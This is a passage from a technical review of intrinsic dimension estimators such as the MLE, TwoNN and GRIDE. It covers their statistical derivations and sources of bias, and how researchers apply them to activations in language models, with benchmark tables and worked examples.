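The numerator is n − 1 instead of n for the same reason that the MLE uses k − 2 instead of k − 1. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula and an exact confidence interval for the dimension. The relative error is about 1/√(n − 2), or 1% for 10,000 points and 10% for 100. The larger error matters when researchers apply TwoNN inside the small neighbourhood of one token.

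Facco and colleagues originally fitted a straight line instead. If F(q) is the share of ratios that are at most q, taking logarithms of the Pareto law gives

−log(1 − F(q)) = d · log q,

which is a line through the origin with slope d. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the ratio T₂/T₁ for each of the n points.
2. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest, and set F to i/n for the i-th one.
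3. Plot −log(1 − F) against log q.
4. Fit a line through the origin, leaving out the largest 10% of the ratios.

The last ratio must be excluded in any case, because its F is 1 and log(1 − F) is therefore infinite. The other large ratios often come from points where the density is not constant, and they can distort the fit. For 2,500 points drawn evenly from a 14-dimensional cube with its opposite faces joined, the slope was 14.09 with all the points and 13.91 without the largest 10% of ratios. For a Swiss roll, it was 2.01 with or without them. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many distant outliers, it was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without the largest 10%.

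The largest ratios can strongly affect the likelihood estimate. Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.35 and 1.80. The likelihood formula gives 4/1.214, or 3.3, and the largest ratio supplies almost half of the sum. If that ratio were 1.50, the estimate would be 3.9. Discarding the top 10% of ratios without otherwise changing the likelihood formula makes the estimate about a third too high, because the remaining logarithms are too small on average. The straight-line fit avoids this because the remaining points keep their original ranks out of n.

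The median offers another way to read off the dimension. Half of the ratios exceed the value of q for which q^(−d) = 1/2, so

median ratio = 2^(1/d), or d = log 2 / log(median ratio).

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) includes this form. The median of the five ratios above is 1.20, which gives an estimate of 3.8 whether the largest ratio is 1.80 or 1.50.

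High dimensions are hard to measure because the median changes very little with d when d is large. It is 2 when d = 1, 1.41 when d = 2, 1.07 when d = 10 and 1.007 when d = 100. In 100 dimensions, half of the points therefore have a second neighbour less than 0.7% farther away than the first. A median of 1.0070 corresponds to a dimension of 99, and a median of 1.0065 to 107, so a small disturbance of the distances changes the estimate considerably.

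### GRIDE and the choice of scale

TwoNN measures dimension at roughly the distance to the second neighbour, which shrinks as the sample grows. Facco and colleagues vary this scale by running TwoNN on random subsamples, in which neighbours are farther apart, and looking for a range of scales over which the estimate stays constant. This wastes data, since an estimate from a 1% subsample has ten times the random error of one from the full set.

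*The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) introduces GRIDE, which keeps all the points and uses more distant neighbours. GRIDE estimates dimension from the ratio T_b/T_a of the distances to the b-th and a-th neighbours, usually with b = 2a. Setting a = 1 gives TwoNN, and a larger a measures the dimension at a larger scale. Most papers call this scale parameter k, although k has a different role in the MLE.

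The derivation again starts from points spread evenly through a ball. Given T_b, the b − 1 inner neighbours each have a volume share, which is the fraction of the ball's volume that lies closer to x than they do. These shares are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the a-th smallest of them is (T_a/T_b)^d. It therefore follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b − a. Rewriting this for the ratio q = T_b/T_a gives the density

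f(q) = d · (q^d − 1)^(b−a−1) / [B(a, b − a) · q^((b−1)d+1)],

where B is the beta function. The estimate is the value of d that maximises the product of these densities over all the points. Except when b = a + 1, no formula gives this value, and a computer has to search for it. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) obtains confidence intervals from how sharply the likelihood curves at its peak.

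When b = 2a, the beta distribution of the volume share is symmetric around one half, so the median of T_2a/T_a is 2^(1/d) at every scale, as in TwoNN. The standard deviation of the volume share falls from 0.29 at a = 1 to 0.04 at a = 64, so each point gives more information at a larger scale, as long as the density is still constant that far out.

Denti and colleagues (2021) explain how the three estimators are related. In a region of constant density, the ratios of successive neighbour distances, T_l/T_(l−1), are independent, and each follows a Pareto law with exponent (l − 1)d. The MLE combines all of these ratios up to the k-th neighbour, TwoNN uses only T₂/T₁, and GRIDE uses the product of those from the a-th to the b-th neighbour. Even with a large k, the MLE therefore includes the shortest distances, where noise is strongest, whereas GRIDE leaves them out.

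Denti and colleagues tested this on 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, with random noise added to all three coordinates. Without the noise, the spiral is a curve of dimension 1.

| Method | Points used | Neighbours compared | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 5,000 | 1st and 2nd | 2.991 | 2.910 to 3.075 |
| TwoNN | 1,000 | 1st and 2nd | 2.990 | 2.811 to 3.182 |
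| TwoNN | 50 | 1st and 2nd | 3.541 | 2.682 to 4.681 |
| TwoNN | 5 | 1st and 2nd | 1.706 | 0.692 to 4.368 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 2nd and 4th | 3.014 | 2.953 to 3.074 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 100th and 200th | 2.699 | 2.688 to 2.710 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 250th and 500th | 1.560 | 1.557 to 1.562 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 750th and 1,500th | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

They count TwoNN's estimate of 3 as an error caused by noise. Under the limit definition, 3 is correct, just as 2 is for the noisy strip. TwoNN estimates the dimension of the noisy cloud, while GRIDE at its largest scale estimates the dimension of the curve underneath it. In the table, the estimate is still falling between the last two scales, so someone who did not already know the curve's dimension could not conclude from these four values alone that it is 1.

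The narrow interval in the last row is also misleading. It excludes the true value of 1, and its calculation assumes that the ratios at different points are independent. When each ball holds 1,500 of the 5,000 points, the balls overlap so much that this assumption fails.

Researchers choose the scale for language models in different ways. Schulte and Rügamer compute GRIDE for six ratios, from T₂/T₁ to T₆₄/T₃₂, and average the results, which gives one curve per model but doesn't tie it to a single scale. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) selects a scale for each model and training checkpoint, within a range where the estimate is stable. This is closer to what the method's designers intended, but two models may then be measured at different scales, and a comparison between them depends on the estimate being truly stable in both ranges. *Scale adaptive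 and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes a version of GRIDE that chooses a separate neighbourhood size for each point.

Increasing the scale can also raise the estimate. *DADApy* (Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tightly wound spiral without noise, which looks one-dimensional up close but two-dimensional from farther away, because its turns appear to fill a disc.

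### What each method assumes

The three methods all assume that points are distributed independently and uniformly over a flat region around x. They differ in how far from x this assumption must hold and in how much of the point cloud must have the same dimension.

| | MLE | TwoNN | GRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances used at each point | All k nearest | 1st and 2nd | a-th and b-th |
| Model must hold out to | k-th neighbour | 2nd neighbour | b-th neighbour |
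| Must have one dimension | Each ball, or the whole cloud if pooled | The whole cloud | The whole cloud |
| Sensitivity to short-range noise | Falls as k grows | Highest | Lowest when a is large |

Larger neighbourhoods reduce the influence of noise, but their points are less likely to be spread evenly over a flat region, as the estimators assume. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* points out that TwoNN is more likely than GRIDE to satisfy this assumption. The trade-off depends on the number of points, because the 128th neighbour may be close by in a cloud of a million points but most of the way across a cloud of 500.

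The pooled methods also need the ratios at different points to be independent, which overlapping neighbourhoods can prevent. Denti and colleagues' 2021 paper illustrates this with 500 points in a square. An estimator that uses all the distances up to the 40th neighbour reuses many of the same points in neighbouring balls. GRIDE with the 20th and 40th neighbours reuses fewer because it uses only two distances per ball. The overlap seems to matter little for TwoNN, since earlier work cited in the paper obtained nearly the same dimension after removing the shared neighbours.

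Real data can also fail to be random. If points are evenly spaced along a line, every point away from the ends has two equally near neighbours, so T₂/T₁ is exactly 1 and TwoNN returns infinity. If the data contain exact duplicates, T₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined. The straight-line fit provides a partial check. If the plotted points curve away from the line, the Pareto law does not describe the data, and the fitted slope is not a dimension.

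None of the formulas uses the number of coordinates. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* notes that the estimate can therefore exceed the ambient dimension, like the slope near the crossing of the line and the plane. The number of principal components is always at most the ambient dimension.

### Other estimators and software

Later work on neural networks also uses two alternatives. Expected simplex skewness (ESS) estimates the dimension from the angles between neighbours, using the volumes of the triangles and higher-dimensional simplices that the data points span. The persistent-homology dimension is based on the total length of the shortest network joining all the points, which grows in proportion to n^((d−1)/d) for n points on a d-dimensional surface.

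Free software covers all the main methods. The Python package DADApy includes TwoNN and GRIDE, and Glielmo and colleagues report that it can analyse a million points on an ordinary laptop within minutes. Another Python package, scikit-dimension, has the widest range of estimators, many of them added for the survey. In R, *intRinsic* (2021) provides TwoNN and GRIDE, with functions that repeat the estimate at several scales. The R package intrinsicDimension, listed on R-universe, includes the MLE and ESS.

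## Errors from sample size, high dimension, noise and curvature

The errors that remain after pooling many points arise when a point's neighbours are not spread evenly around it on a flat surface. Small samples, edges, curvature, uneven density and noise can each cause this, and some raise the estimate while others lower it.

### Neighbourhoods that reach the edge

The estimators need neighbourhoods that are small compared with the point cloud. If N points evenly fill a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the point nearest the centre is roughly N^(−1/d) away from it. With 10,000 points, this distance is 0.01 for d = 2, 0.40 for d = 10 and 0.83 for d = 50.

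Neighbourhoods this wide cross the edge of the cloud as they grow, which lowers the estimate. Consider a point that is 0.1 from the end of a long line. Up to r = 0.1, its neighbours lie on both sides and the slope is 1. Beyond that, only one side supplies new points, so the slope drops to 0.5 and then recovers slowly, reaching 0.67 at r = 0.2 and 0.83 at r = 0.5. For a point exactly at the end of the line, the slope is always 1 because the neighbours lie on one side at every radius.

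In high dimensions, almost every point is close to an edge. For example, 99.5% of the volume of a 50-dimensional unit ball lies in the outer tenth of its radius, since 0.9^50 is about 0.005. A step of length r from a point on the surface stays inside the ball only if the cosine of its angle with the inward direction is at least r/2. The rate at which new neighbours appear, F′(r), is therefore proportional to r^(d−1) times the share of directions that meet this condition, which shrinks quickly as r grows. Among 10,000 points in this ball, the nearest neighbour of a surface point is about 0.99 away, and at that distance the slope of log F(r) against log r is about 34 instead of 50.

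The share of a shape's volume near its edge does not always grow with dimension. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* gives the example of a shell of fixed thickness, the product of a (d − 1)-dimensional sphere and an interval of length 2. The share of its volume within a distance δ of an edge is δ for every d.

### How large the shortfall is

Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the MLE with 20 neighbours on data of known dimension, using 20 data sets of 5,000 points spread uniformly through a ball for each dimension. Both estimates fell further below the true dimension as it rose, and the MLE did so at other neighbourhood sizes too. Earlier demonstrations, such as Levina and Bickel's, used low-dimensional data and found small errors.

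In a second test, Schulte and Rügamer fixed the true dimension at 50 and varied the number of coordinates. Both estimates stayed too low but hardly changed. This is expected, because adding constant coordinates does not change any distances. The number of coordinates alone therefore does not explain why estimates are low or high.

*A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* measures the size of the error in benchmarks. Each figure below is an average over 20 random samples of 5,000 points, and each method uses the same setting for all the shapes. DANCo estimates dimension by comparing the distances and angles between neighbours with those in samples from spheres of known dimension.

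| Shape | True dimension | MLE | TwoNN | GRIDE | ESS | DANCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 10 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Cube | 17 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Cube | 24 | 18.7 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| Cube | 70 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| Paraboloid | 9 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Curved, with uneven density | 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
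| Curved, in 72 coordinates | 12 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 16.9 |

The MLE's estimate for the 70-dimensional cube was only 43.2, even with its most accurate setting. Adding data raised TwoNN's estimate for this cube only slightly, from 38.1 with 625 points to 39.9 with 2,500 and 41.7 with 5,000.

### Curvature and uneven density

Curvature can push the estimate up or down. On the surface of a d-dimensional sphere of radius 1, which has no edge, the number of points within a straight-line distance r of x grows at the rate

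F′(r) ∝ r^(d−1) · (1 − r²/4)^((d−2)/2).

The first factor is the flat case, and the second is the effect of curvature. On a circle (d = 1), the second factor is greater than 1 and increases with r, so the slope exceeds 1. On an ordinary sphere (d = 2), it equals 1, so the slope is 2 at every scale. On spheres of higher dimension, it decreases with r, so the slope is less than d.

This formula accounts for the error on the 10-dimensional sphere in the survey. At the typical distance of a nearest neighbour, the slope is 9.2 for 625 points and 9.5 for 5,000 points, the same values that TwoNN returned. A slope of 9.9 would require about 11 million points.

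*Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020) attributes underestimates to finite samples and overestimates to curvature. Curvature does lead to overestimates on the circle, but not on the 10-dimensional sphere. The survey's results are also mixed. At the lowest point of a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, the MLE fell slightly as the curvature or k increased. On the set of rotations of four-dimensional space, a curved six-dimensional shape with no edge, it settled above 6 as k increased.

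Uneven density has a similar effect at a peak, where the density falls in every direction, so no denser side offsets a sparser one. For example, if points in a plane have a density proportional to e^(−r) at distance r from x, the slope for x is 1.93 at r = 0.1 and 1.39 at r = 1, although the true dimension is 2. At a low point of the density, the slope is too high. The errors from curvature and uneven density both grow with the size of the neighbourhood, so they mainly affect estimates with a large k.

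### Noise

As with the noisy spiral, noise mainly raises estimates made with a small k. A network normally adds no random noise when it processes an input, so noise in activations means small variations in many directions.

Noise adds up over the coordinates. If each of 4,096 coordinates has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise alone puts any two points about 0.01 · √(2 · 4,096) ≈ 0.9 apart. Noise that is negligible in each coordinate can therefore make up most of the distance between activations. Collecting more data does not help, because it brings neighbours closer together until most of the distance between them is noise.

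In the survey, TwoNN returned 5.9 for 2,500 points on a six-dimensional sphere in 11-dimensional space. With Gaussian noise, it returned 8.6 at the lowest noise level (0.01) and 10.2 at the next (0.1). These levels are standard deviations in the survey's text but variances in its tables. For TwoNN, variances fit better. The nearest neighbours on this sphere are about 0.37 apart, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would shift two points relative to each other by only about 0.03 in the five directions that leave the sphere. With a variance of 0.01, the shift would be about 0.32, enough to explain the jump from 5.9 to 8.6.

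At the same labelled noise level, the MLE's estimate rose only from 5.89 to 5.92, as would be expected if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. The two methods may therefore have received different amounts of noise, so the table is poor evidence that the MLE resists noise better. Isolated outliers did much less harm. Stretching 250 of the 2,500 points far away from the sphere left TwoNN's estimate at 5.9.

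Facco and colleagues say TwoNN can be used on a manifold with high-dimensional noise. This requires thinning the data until neighbours are farther apart than the scale of the noise.

### Reading a plot of estimate against scale

Researchers look for these errors by plotting the estimate against the number of neighbours, k. For a gently curved surface with a little noise, the estimate starts too high, levels off and then drifts again as the neighbourhoods reach bends and edges. On the level stretch, called the plateau, the number of neighbours grows as a fixed power of the radius, and that power is the dimension at those scales. It equals the true dimension only if the cloud has no further structure at smaller scales and no edge or bend affects the whole range.

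The width of a plateau should be measured in distance, not in k, because the distance to the k-th neighbour grows roughly as k^(1/d). Going from the 10th to the 100th neighbour multiplies the distance by 3.2 in two dimensions, by 1.26 in 10 dimensions and by 1.05 in 50. In a high-dimensional cloud, estimates at different k therefore reflect nearly the same scale and have nearly the same error, so the curve can be flat even when the estimates are wrong.

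Two methods can agree on a wrong estimate. The survey compared the MLE with TLE, which also uses the distances among neighbours, on 2,500 points with k from 4 to 50. Both converged on a value below 6 for the six-dimensional sphere and on a value above 6 for the set of rotations, which is six-dimensional too.

Subsampling, also called decimation, has much the same effect as raising k. If we keep a random tenth of the points, a point's nearest remaining neighbour is typically about its tenth nearest in the full cloud. TwoNN on the subsample then measures dimension at roughly the same scale as GRIDE with the 10th and 20th neighbours. Averaging over several subsamples of the same size reduces the random error.

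If short-range noise is the main problem, the estimate falls as we thin the cloud and then levels off at the dimension of the underlying surface. The estimate also falls if the dimension is too high for the sample, but it keeps declining slowly. TwoNN's estimate for the 70-dimensional cube, for example, falls from 41.7 with 5,000 points to 38.1 with 625. Someone who did not know the shape might mistake the cube for a noisy surface of about 38 dimensions.

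Thinning is also less useful in high dimensions, because keeping one point in 100 multiplies the distance between neighbours by 10 in two dimensions but only by 1.26 in 20. The IDEA estimator instead fits the estimates from subsamples with a curve that levels off, and reports the value it levels off at. Its accuracy depends on whether the curve has the right form at sample sizes far larger than those available.

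### Estimates as lower bounds

Researchers usually defend low estimates by arguing that they are lower bounds on the true dimension and that only comparisons between them matter. Schulte and Rügamer cite Ansuini and colleagues as an example. These two claims hold under different conditions.

An estimate is a lower bound only if the errors that push it down outweigh those that push it up. In a high-dimensional cloud of points, the edges usually push the estimate down enough for this to hold. Noise and some kinds of curvature push it up, and the estimates for the 12-dimensional shape in the table are all above 12.

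A comparison of dimensions can be safe even when one of the estimates is biased. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses TwoNN to compare the dimension of natural images of a concept with that of a network's perceptual manifold, the set of inputs that the network recognises as that concept. Edge effects make the estimates for the perceptual manifolds too low, while the natural images have a dimension low enough to estimate reliably. Even these low estimates far exceed the natural images' dimension, so correcting the error would only widen the gap.

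Most comparisons are between two estimates that are both too low. Their order is still correct if each is the same increasing function of the true dimension of its cloud. But that function depends on the number of points, the neighbourhood size, the shape, the density and the noise.

In the benchmark, with 5,000 points from each shape, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 7.4 for the nine-dimensional paraboloid and 6.6 for the 10-dimensional shape with uneven density. The MLE, GRIDE, ESS and DANCo also gave the paraboloid the higher estimate. The difference in density hid a difference of one dimension, and activations from two sets of texts with different vocabularies can also differ in density.

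Even when estimates preserve the order of the true dimensions, they do not preserve the size of the differences. TwoNN's estimates for the 24- and 70-dimensional cubes differ by 23, while the true dimensions differ by 46. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the condition fails for the most common comparison, between the layers of one network.

### Calibration and other checks

Calibration lets us measure an estimator's bias instead of assuming it. We generate point clouds of known dimension with the same number of points and coordinates as the activations, run the estimator on them with the same settings, and plot the estimated dimension against the true one. To correct an estimate, we use the plot to find the true dimension that would produce it. The clouds should have as many coordinates as the activations because noise and curvature can extend into the extra directions.

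The cubes in the table form such a calibration curve. TwoNN estimated 14.6 dimensions for an 18-dimensional curved shape in the survey, and interpolating between the cubes of 17 and 24 dimensions corrects this to about 17.5. For the 10-dimensional shape with uneven density, the same correction would only raise the estimate from 6.6 to about 7.

Some estimators have a built-in correction and fail for the same reason. DANCo uses spheres as its reference and is accurate on cubes, but it returned 16.9 for the 12-dimensional shape, farther from the truth than TwoNN's 13.2. *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* takes the median of the local estimates and corrects it with an exponential formula tested on benchmark data. Such a formula is accurate only to the extent that the benchmark shapes resemble the data. The shape of activations is unknown, so it is safer to calibrate against several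 shapes and report the range.

Comparing estimators helps only if they rely on different information. The MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE use the same distances and the same assumption about them, and all gave about 40 for the 70-dimensional cube. ESS, which uses angles, gave 67.6. A large gap between ESS and the distance-based methods suggests that at least one estimate is wrong, but it does not show which. ESS was less accurate than the others on the 12-dimensional shape, where it gave 18.2.

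The survey recommends trying a range of estimators and settings, but found none satisfactory on curved data with more than six dimensions. Choosing settings after the fact can also mislead. Local PCA, which counts the large principal components in each neighbourhood, gave the correct dimension for almost every benchmark shape with the right cut-off. But on the 12-dimensional shape, eight standard cut-off rules gave averages from 11.1 to 23.3, and a researcher who doesn't know the true dimension can't tell which rule is right.

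## Choosing the points, the reference set and the neighbourhood in a language model

A layer of a language model is a function that turns text into activations. Only a set of activations has a dimension, so a researcher must first choose the texts and tokens that produce them. Using every activation the layer could produce does not avoid this choice, because Schulte and Rügamer prove that this set has dimension zero. The vocabulary is finite, so one could list all possible prompts in order, and each position in each prompt produces a single activation. Each activation that can occur therefore has positive probability, so the pointwise dimension is 0 for the same reason as in a finite set of points.

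Every positive dimension that researchers report for a language model therefore describes a particular sample at a particular scale. Two samples from the same layer can have very different dimensions without either estimate being wrong.

### Three clouds from one layer

Researchers mostly use one of three point clouds.

| Cloud | What receives one estimate | What differs between the points |
|---|---|---|
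| Last token of many prompts | The layer, or each prompt | The whole text up to that token |
| Tokens from a whole corpus | Each token, usually averaged over the layer | The word and its context |
| All tokens of one prompt | Each prompt | The word and its position in one text |

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used the activation at the last token of each sequence as a point. The last token carries information about the whole sequence, and its final activation is the only one the model uses to predict what comes next. They took 50,000 different 20-token sequences, which could stop mid-sentence, from each of three text collections and divided them into groups of 10,000. For each group, they estimated one dimension per layer in five models, including Llama-3-8B. The estimates were in the tens or below, although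 each activation has 4,096 coordinates. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models they tested at that length.

A point cloud from a single prompt leaves out the differences between texts. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, took the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 prompts and estimated a separate dimension for each prompt and layer. Each estimate describes how many ways the tokens of one text differ from one another. An earlier version of the paper appeared as *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025).

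Shuffling the words has opposite effects on the dimension of these two clouds. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences, the last-token dimension fell in the middle layers. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens within a prompt, the prompt's dimension rose, and more thorough shuffling raised it further. Both groups found their effect in Llama-3-8B using GRIDE, so neither the model nor the estimator explains the difference.

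Within one text, shuffling may let tokens vary more independently, because the tokens of a coherent text share a topic and refer to one another. Across many texts, a model can extract a different meaning from each coherent sequence but little from a shuffled one, so the last tokens of shuffled sequences may have fewer ways to differ. A statement such as "shuffling lowers the dimension of layer 12" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which points form the cloud.

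### Averaging local estimates over a corpus

*Less is More* measures the cloud of tokens from a whole corpus with a local version of TwoNN. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Choose M text sequences at random from the corpus.
2. Run them through the model and keep the activation of every token at one layer.
3. Remove duplicate activations.
4. Choose N of the remaining activations at random.
5. For each chosen activation, find its L nearest neighbours among the N.
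6. Run TwoNN on each group of neighbours as if it were a complete cloud, and average the N results.

The main experiments use M = 7,000, N = 60,000 and L = 128, so each sequence contributes about nine tokens on average. TwoNN cannot handle duplicate activations, which are common in models that read from left to right. The first token in these models has no earlier context, so every sequence that starts with "The" has the same first activation.

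A larger N puts the activations closer together, so TwoNN measures the dimension at a smaller scale. L determines the size of the region that shares one estimate. With L = 128 and N = 60,000, the region contains the nearest 0.2% of the cloud. An experiment in the same paper on a small model that learns arithmetic uses up to 3,000 tokens and L = 64, so with 3,000 tokens the region contains 2.1% of the cloud. If both samples came from the same eight-dimensional cloud, the second region would be about a third wider.

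L also causes an edge error, because TwoNN ignores every activation outside the group of 128. Suppose the 128 points evenly fill a 10-dimensional ball of radius 1. The centre's nearest neighbour is then typically about 0.62 away, while half of the points lie within 0.07 of the surface. Many of those points have closer neighbours just outside the ball, but TwoNN only measures distances to points inside it. The estimate is therefore too low, as it is for a small cloud with an edge, even though the full cloud continues in every direction.

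The estimates are fairly stable within the ranges that *Less is More* tested on RoBERTa, a language model that reads in both directions. The mean estimate settled as M rose from 2,000 to 16,000 sequences and as N rose from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Smaller L gave a wider spread of estimates between tokens. *Less is More* interprets this spread as a sign that the local dimension really varies, but random error would also widen it. The relative error is about 27% for an estimate from 16 ratios and 9% for one from 128.

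Random error does not explain all of the variation at L = 128. On a collection of dialogues, the middle half of the token estimates ran from about 5.5 to 8, with a median near 7. If every token had dimension 7, a 9% random error would spread the middle half over only about 0.8, instead of 2.5. Some of the remaining spread could come from differences in density or curvature rather than dimension.

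Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of RoBERTa's 768 coordinates also changed the estimates by more than 1, although smaller amounts had little effect. Because the absolute value depends on all these choices, *Less is More* advises against comparing it between model architectures and relies instead on how the mean estimate changes during training with fixed settings.

### A separate reference set

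The algorithm above draws each point's neighbours from the same activations it measures, so adding texts to the sample can change the estimates for those already in it. This matters little for an average over a large corpus, but it is a problem when each text needs its own score. A news article will have different neighbours and a different estimated dimension when measured alongside 10,000 recipes than when measured alongside 10,000 other news articles.

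Domenichelli and colleagues avoid this problem with a fixed reference set of 15,000 excerpts from The Pile, a large collection of English text. They evaluate a separate set of 2,000 excerpts and take each one's neighbours only from the reference set, so an excerpt's score does not depend on which others they evaluate. They use these scores to study which linguistic properties accompany a high or low dimension.

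Increasing the reference set from 12,000 to 15,000 excerpts changed the median estimate for Pythia-6.9B by 0.8% with 100 neighbours and by 2.5% with 1,000. The evaluation excerpts ranked in much the same order with each of five independently drawn reference sets. The main experiments use 1,000 neighbours because small neighbourhoods gave unstable scores.

A neighbourhood of 1,000 points is one fifteenth of the reference set, which is hardly local in a high-dimensional cloud. If the reference points evenly filled a 20-dimensional ball, a smaller ball with the same centre would need 87% of the full radius to contain 1,000 of them. Domenichelli and colleagues therefore warn that an estimate can be stable without being local.

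A reference set can also be unsuitable for a particular text. Suppose the reference points lie along a line, and the text's activation lies on the same line, at a distance of 1 beyond the last reference point. If the nearest neighbours are spread evenly between distances 1 and 1.1, the maximum-likelihood estimate is about 21, although a line has dimension 1. The neighbours' distances are nearly equal only because all the reference points are far from the activation, so a high estimate can mean that the text is unlike anything in the reference set.

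Domenichelli and colleagues' main estimator, ESS, is less prone to this error because they leave out the evaluated activation and use only the angles among its neighbours. But the score then describes the excerpt's neighbours in the reference set, so two excerpts with the same 1,000 neighbours receive the same score, even if one's activation lies in the middle of them and the other's lies far outside.

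### Distance and normalisation

All these studies use Euclidean distance, which depends on the lengths of activations as well as their directions. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) shows how much the lengths can matter. Quemy studied tables of input embeddings, which have one row per token, and found that many contain a group of unusually short rows.

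Suppose most rows have length 1 and point in many different directions. Two such rows are nearly perpendicular, so they lie about 1.41 apart. A very short row lies near the origin, about 1 away from each of these rows. If the table has a few very short rows, the two nearest neighbours of a typical row are both short rows, at almost the same distance. If those distances are 1.000 and 1.002, the inverse of the log of their ratio is about 500, whatever the dimension of the table.

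Quemy used the MLE with five neighbours and compared the original tables with two corrected versions. One omits the shortest 10% of the rows, and the other rescales every row to length 1.

| Model | Original rows | Shortest 10% removed | All rows rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Gemma-4 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Pythia-160M | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 754 | 74 | 34 |
| GLM-4.7 | 71 | 18 | 90 |

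Removing a random 10% of the rows instead raised the estimates slightly, so having fewer points did not cause the drop. For the Pythia models, the original estimates rose from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. After the short rows were removed, the estimates were between about 10 and 17 at every size, so most of the apparent growth with model size came from the short rows.

Rescaling failed for GLM-4.7 because the model has 485 rows close to zero that all point in the same direction. Rescaling turns these rows into a dense cluster, and all five neighbours of each nearby token are in that cluster.

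Quemy's results also weaken Robinson and colleagues' evidence for very high dimensions around typical tokens in GPT-2, where they found a median of 389 at small radii. Quemy ran their code on 4,000 tokens and obtained a median of 507, which fell to 41 without the short rows. At larger radii, removing these rows changed the median only from 46 to 57. The manifold test's few rejections mostly survived the removal, falling from three tokens to two.

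These measurements come from embedding tables, and hidden layers may not contain a similar group. It is still easy to compare the lengths of a layer's activations before estimating its dimension.

Rescaling to length 1 amounts to comparing directions only, which researchers often describe as using cosine distance. But entering the usual cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, into the estimators gives a different result. For two vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is

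|u − v|² = 2(1 − cos θ),

so cosine distance is half the square of the Euclidean distance. Squaring the distances doubles every log ratio, and the MLE and TwoNN then return exactly half the dimension. Two papers that both report "cosine distance" could therefore obtain 12 and 24 from the same activations.

Many language models apply a similar rescaling after the last layer. This final normalisation gives all activations roughly the same length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. For many models, the widely used Transformers library returns the last layer's activations with this normalisation applied and the other layers' activations without it. The last point on a curve of dimension against layer then reflects the normalisation as well as the layer.

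If length varies independently of direction, the rescaling reduces the true dimension by one, just as projecting a filled ball onto its surface does. One of the estimators that Domenichelli and colleagues use as a check projects each neighbourhood onto a sphere and then adds this dimension back. The learned factors leave the true dimension unchanged unless one of them is zero, but they change which activations are neighbours, so the estimate can change by more than one.

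### When the neighbours share a word

In a last-token cloud, the estimate also depends on how many different words the prompts end with. Osman and colleagues isolated this effect by changing only the final word. They prepared about 84 million samples from English Wikipedia articles. Each sample was four consecutive sentences, with the fourth cut off at a randomly chosen word. They kept the samples ending in nouns, except rare nouns and words often used as other parts of speech.

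They then built eleven data sets of N = 10,000 samples each. The number of different final nouns, n, ranged from 1 to 10,000 across the data sets, and each noun ended m = N/n samples. The sentences before the noun always differed. For each layer of Qwen3-8B, they estimated the dimension with GRIDE at six neighbourhood sizes from k = 16 to k = 512. Here k is the rank of the farther of the two neighbours that GRIDE compares, so at k = 128 it compares the distances to the 64th and 128th neighbours.

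At every k, the data sets formed two groups, one with few nouns and low estimates throughout the network, and one with many nouns and high estimates. Adding nouns lowered the estimates in the first group and raised them in the second, where they eventually levelled off.

The explanation rests on activations of the same word being closer to one another than to those of other words. A sample then has up to m − 1 close neighbours that end in the same noun. If k is less than m, both neighbours that GRIDE compares can come from this group, and the estimate measures how the activation of one noun varies with its context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must end in other nouns, and the estimate measures how the vocabulary is spread out, which is the global regime. The switch begins where k = m, or

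n = N/k.

For k = 128 and N = 10,000, the transition begins at about 78 nouns (10,000/128) and ends at about 156, where even the 64th neighbour must end in a different noun. If m is the number of points per noun, the minimum share of neighbours with a different noun is 1 − (m − 1)/k, or zero if this is negative.

| Different nouns | Samples per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | Least share of other nouns |
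|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | Can be the same noun | Can be the same noun | 0% |
| 50 | 200 | Can be the same noun | Can be the same noun | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | Can be the same noun | Another noun | 23% |
| 250 | 40 | Another noun | Another noun | 70% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Another noun | Another noun | 93% |
| 10,000 | 1 | Another noun | Another noun | 100% |

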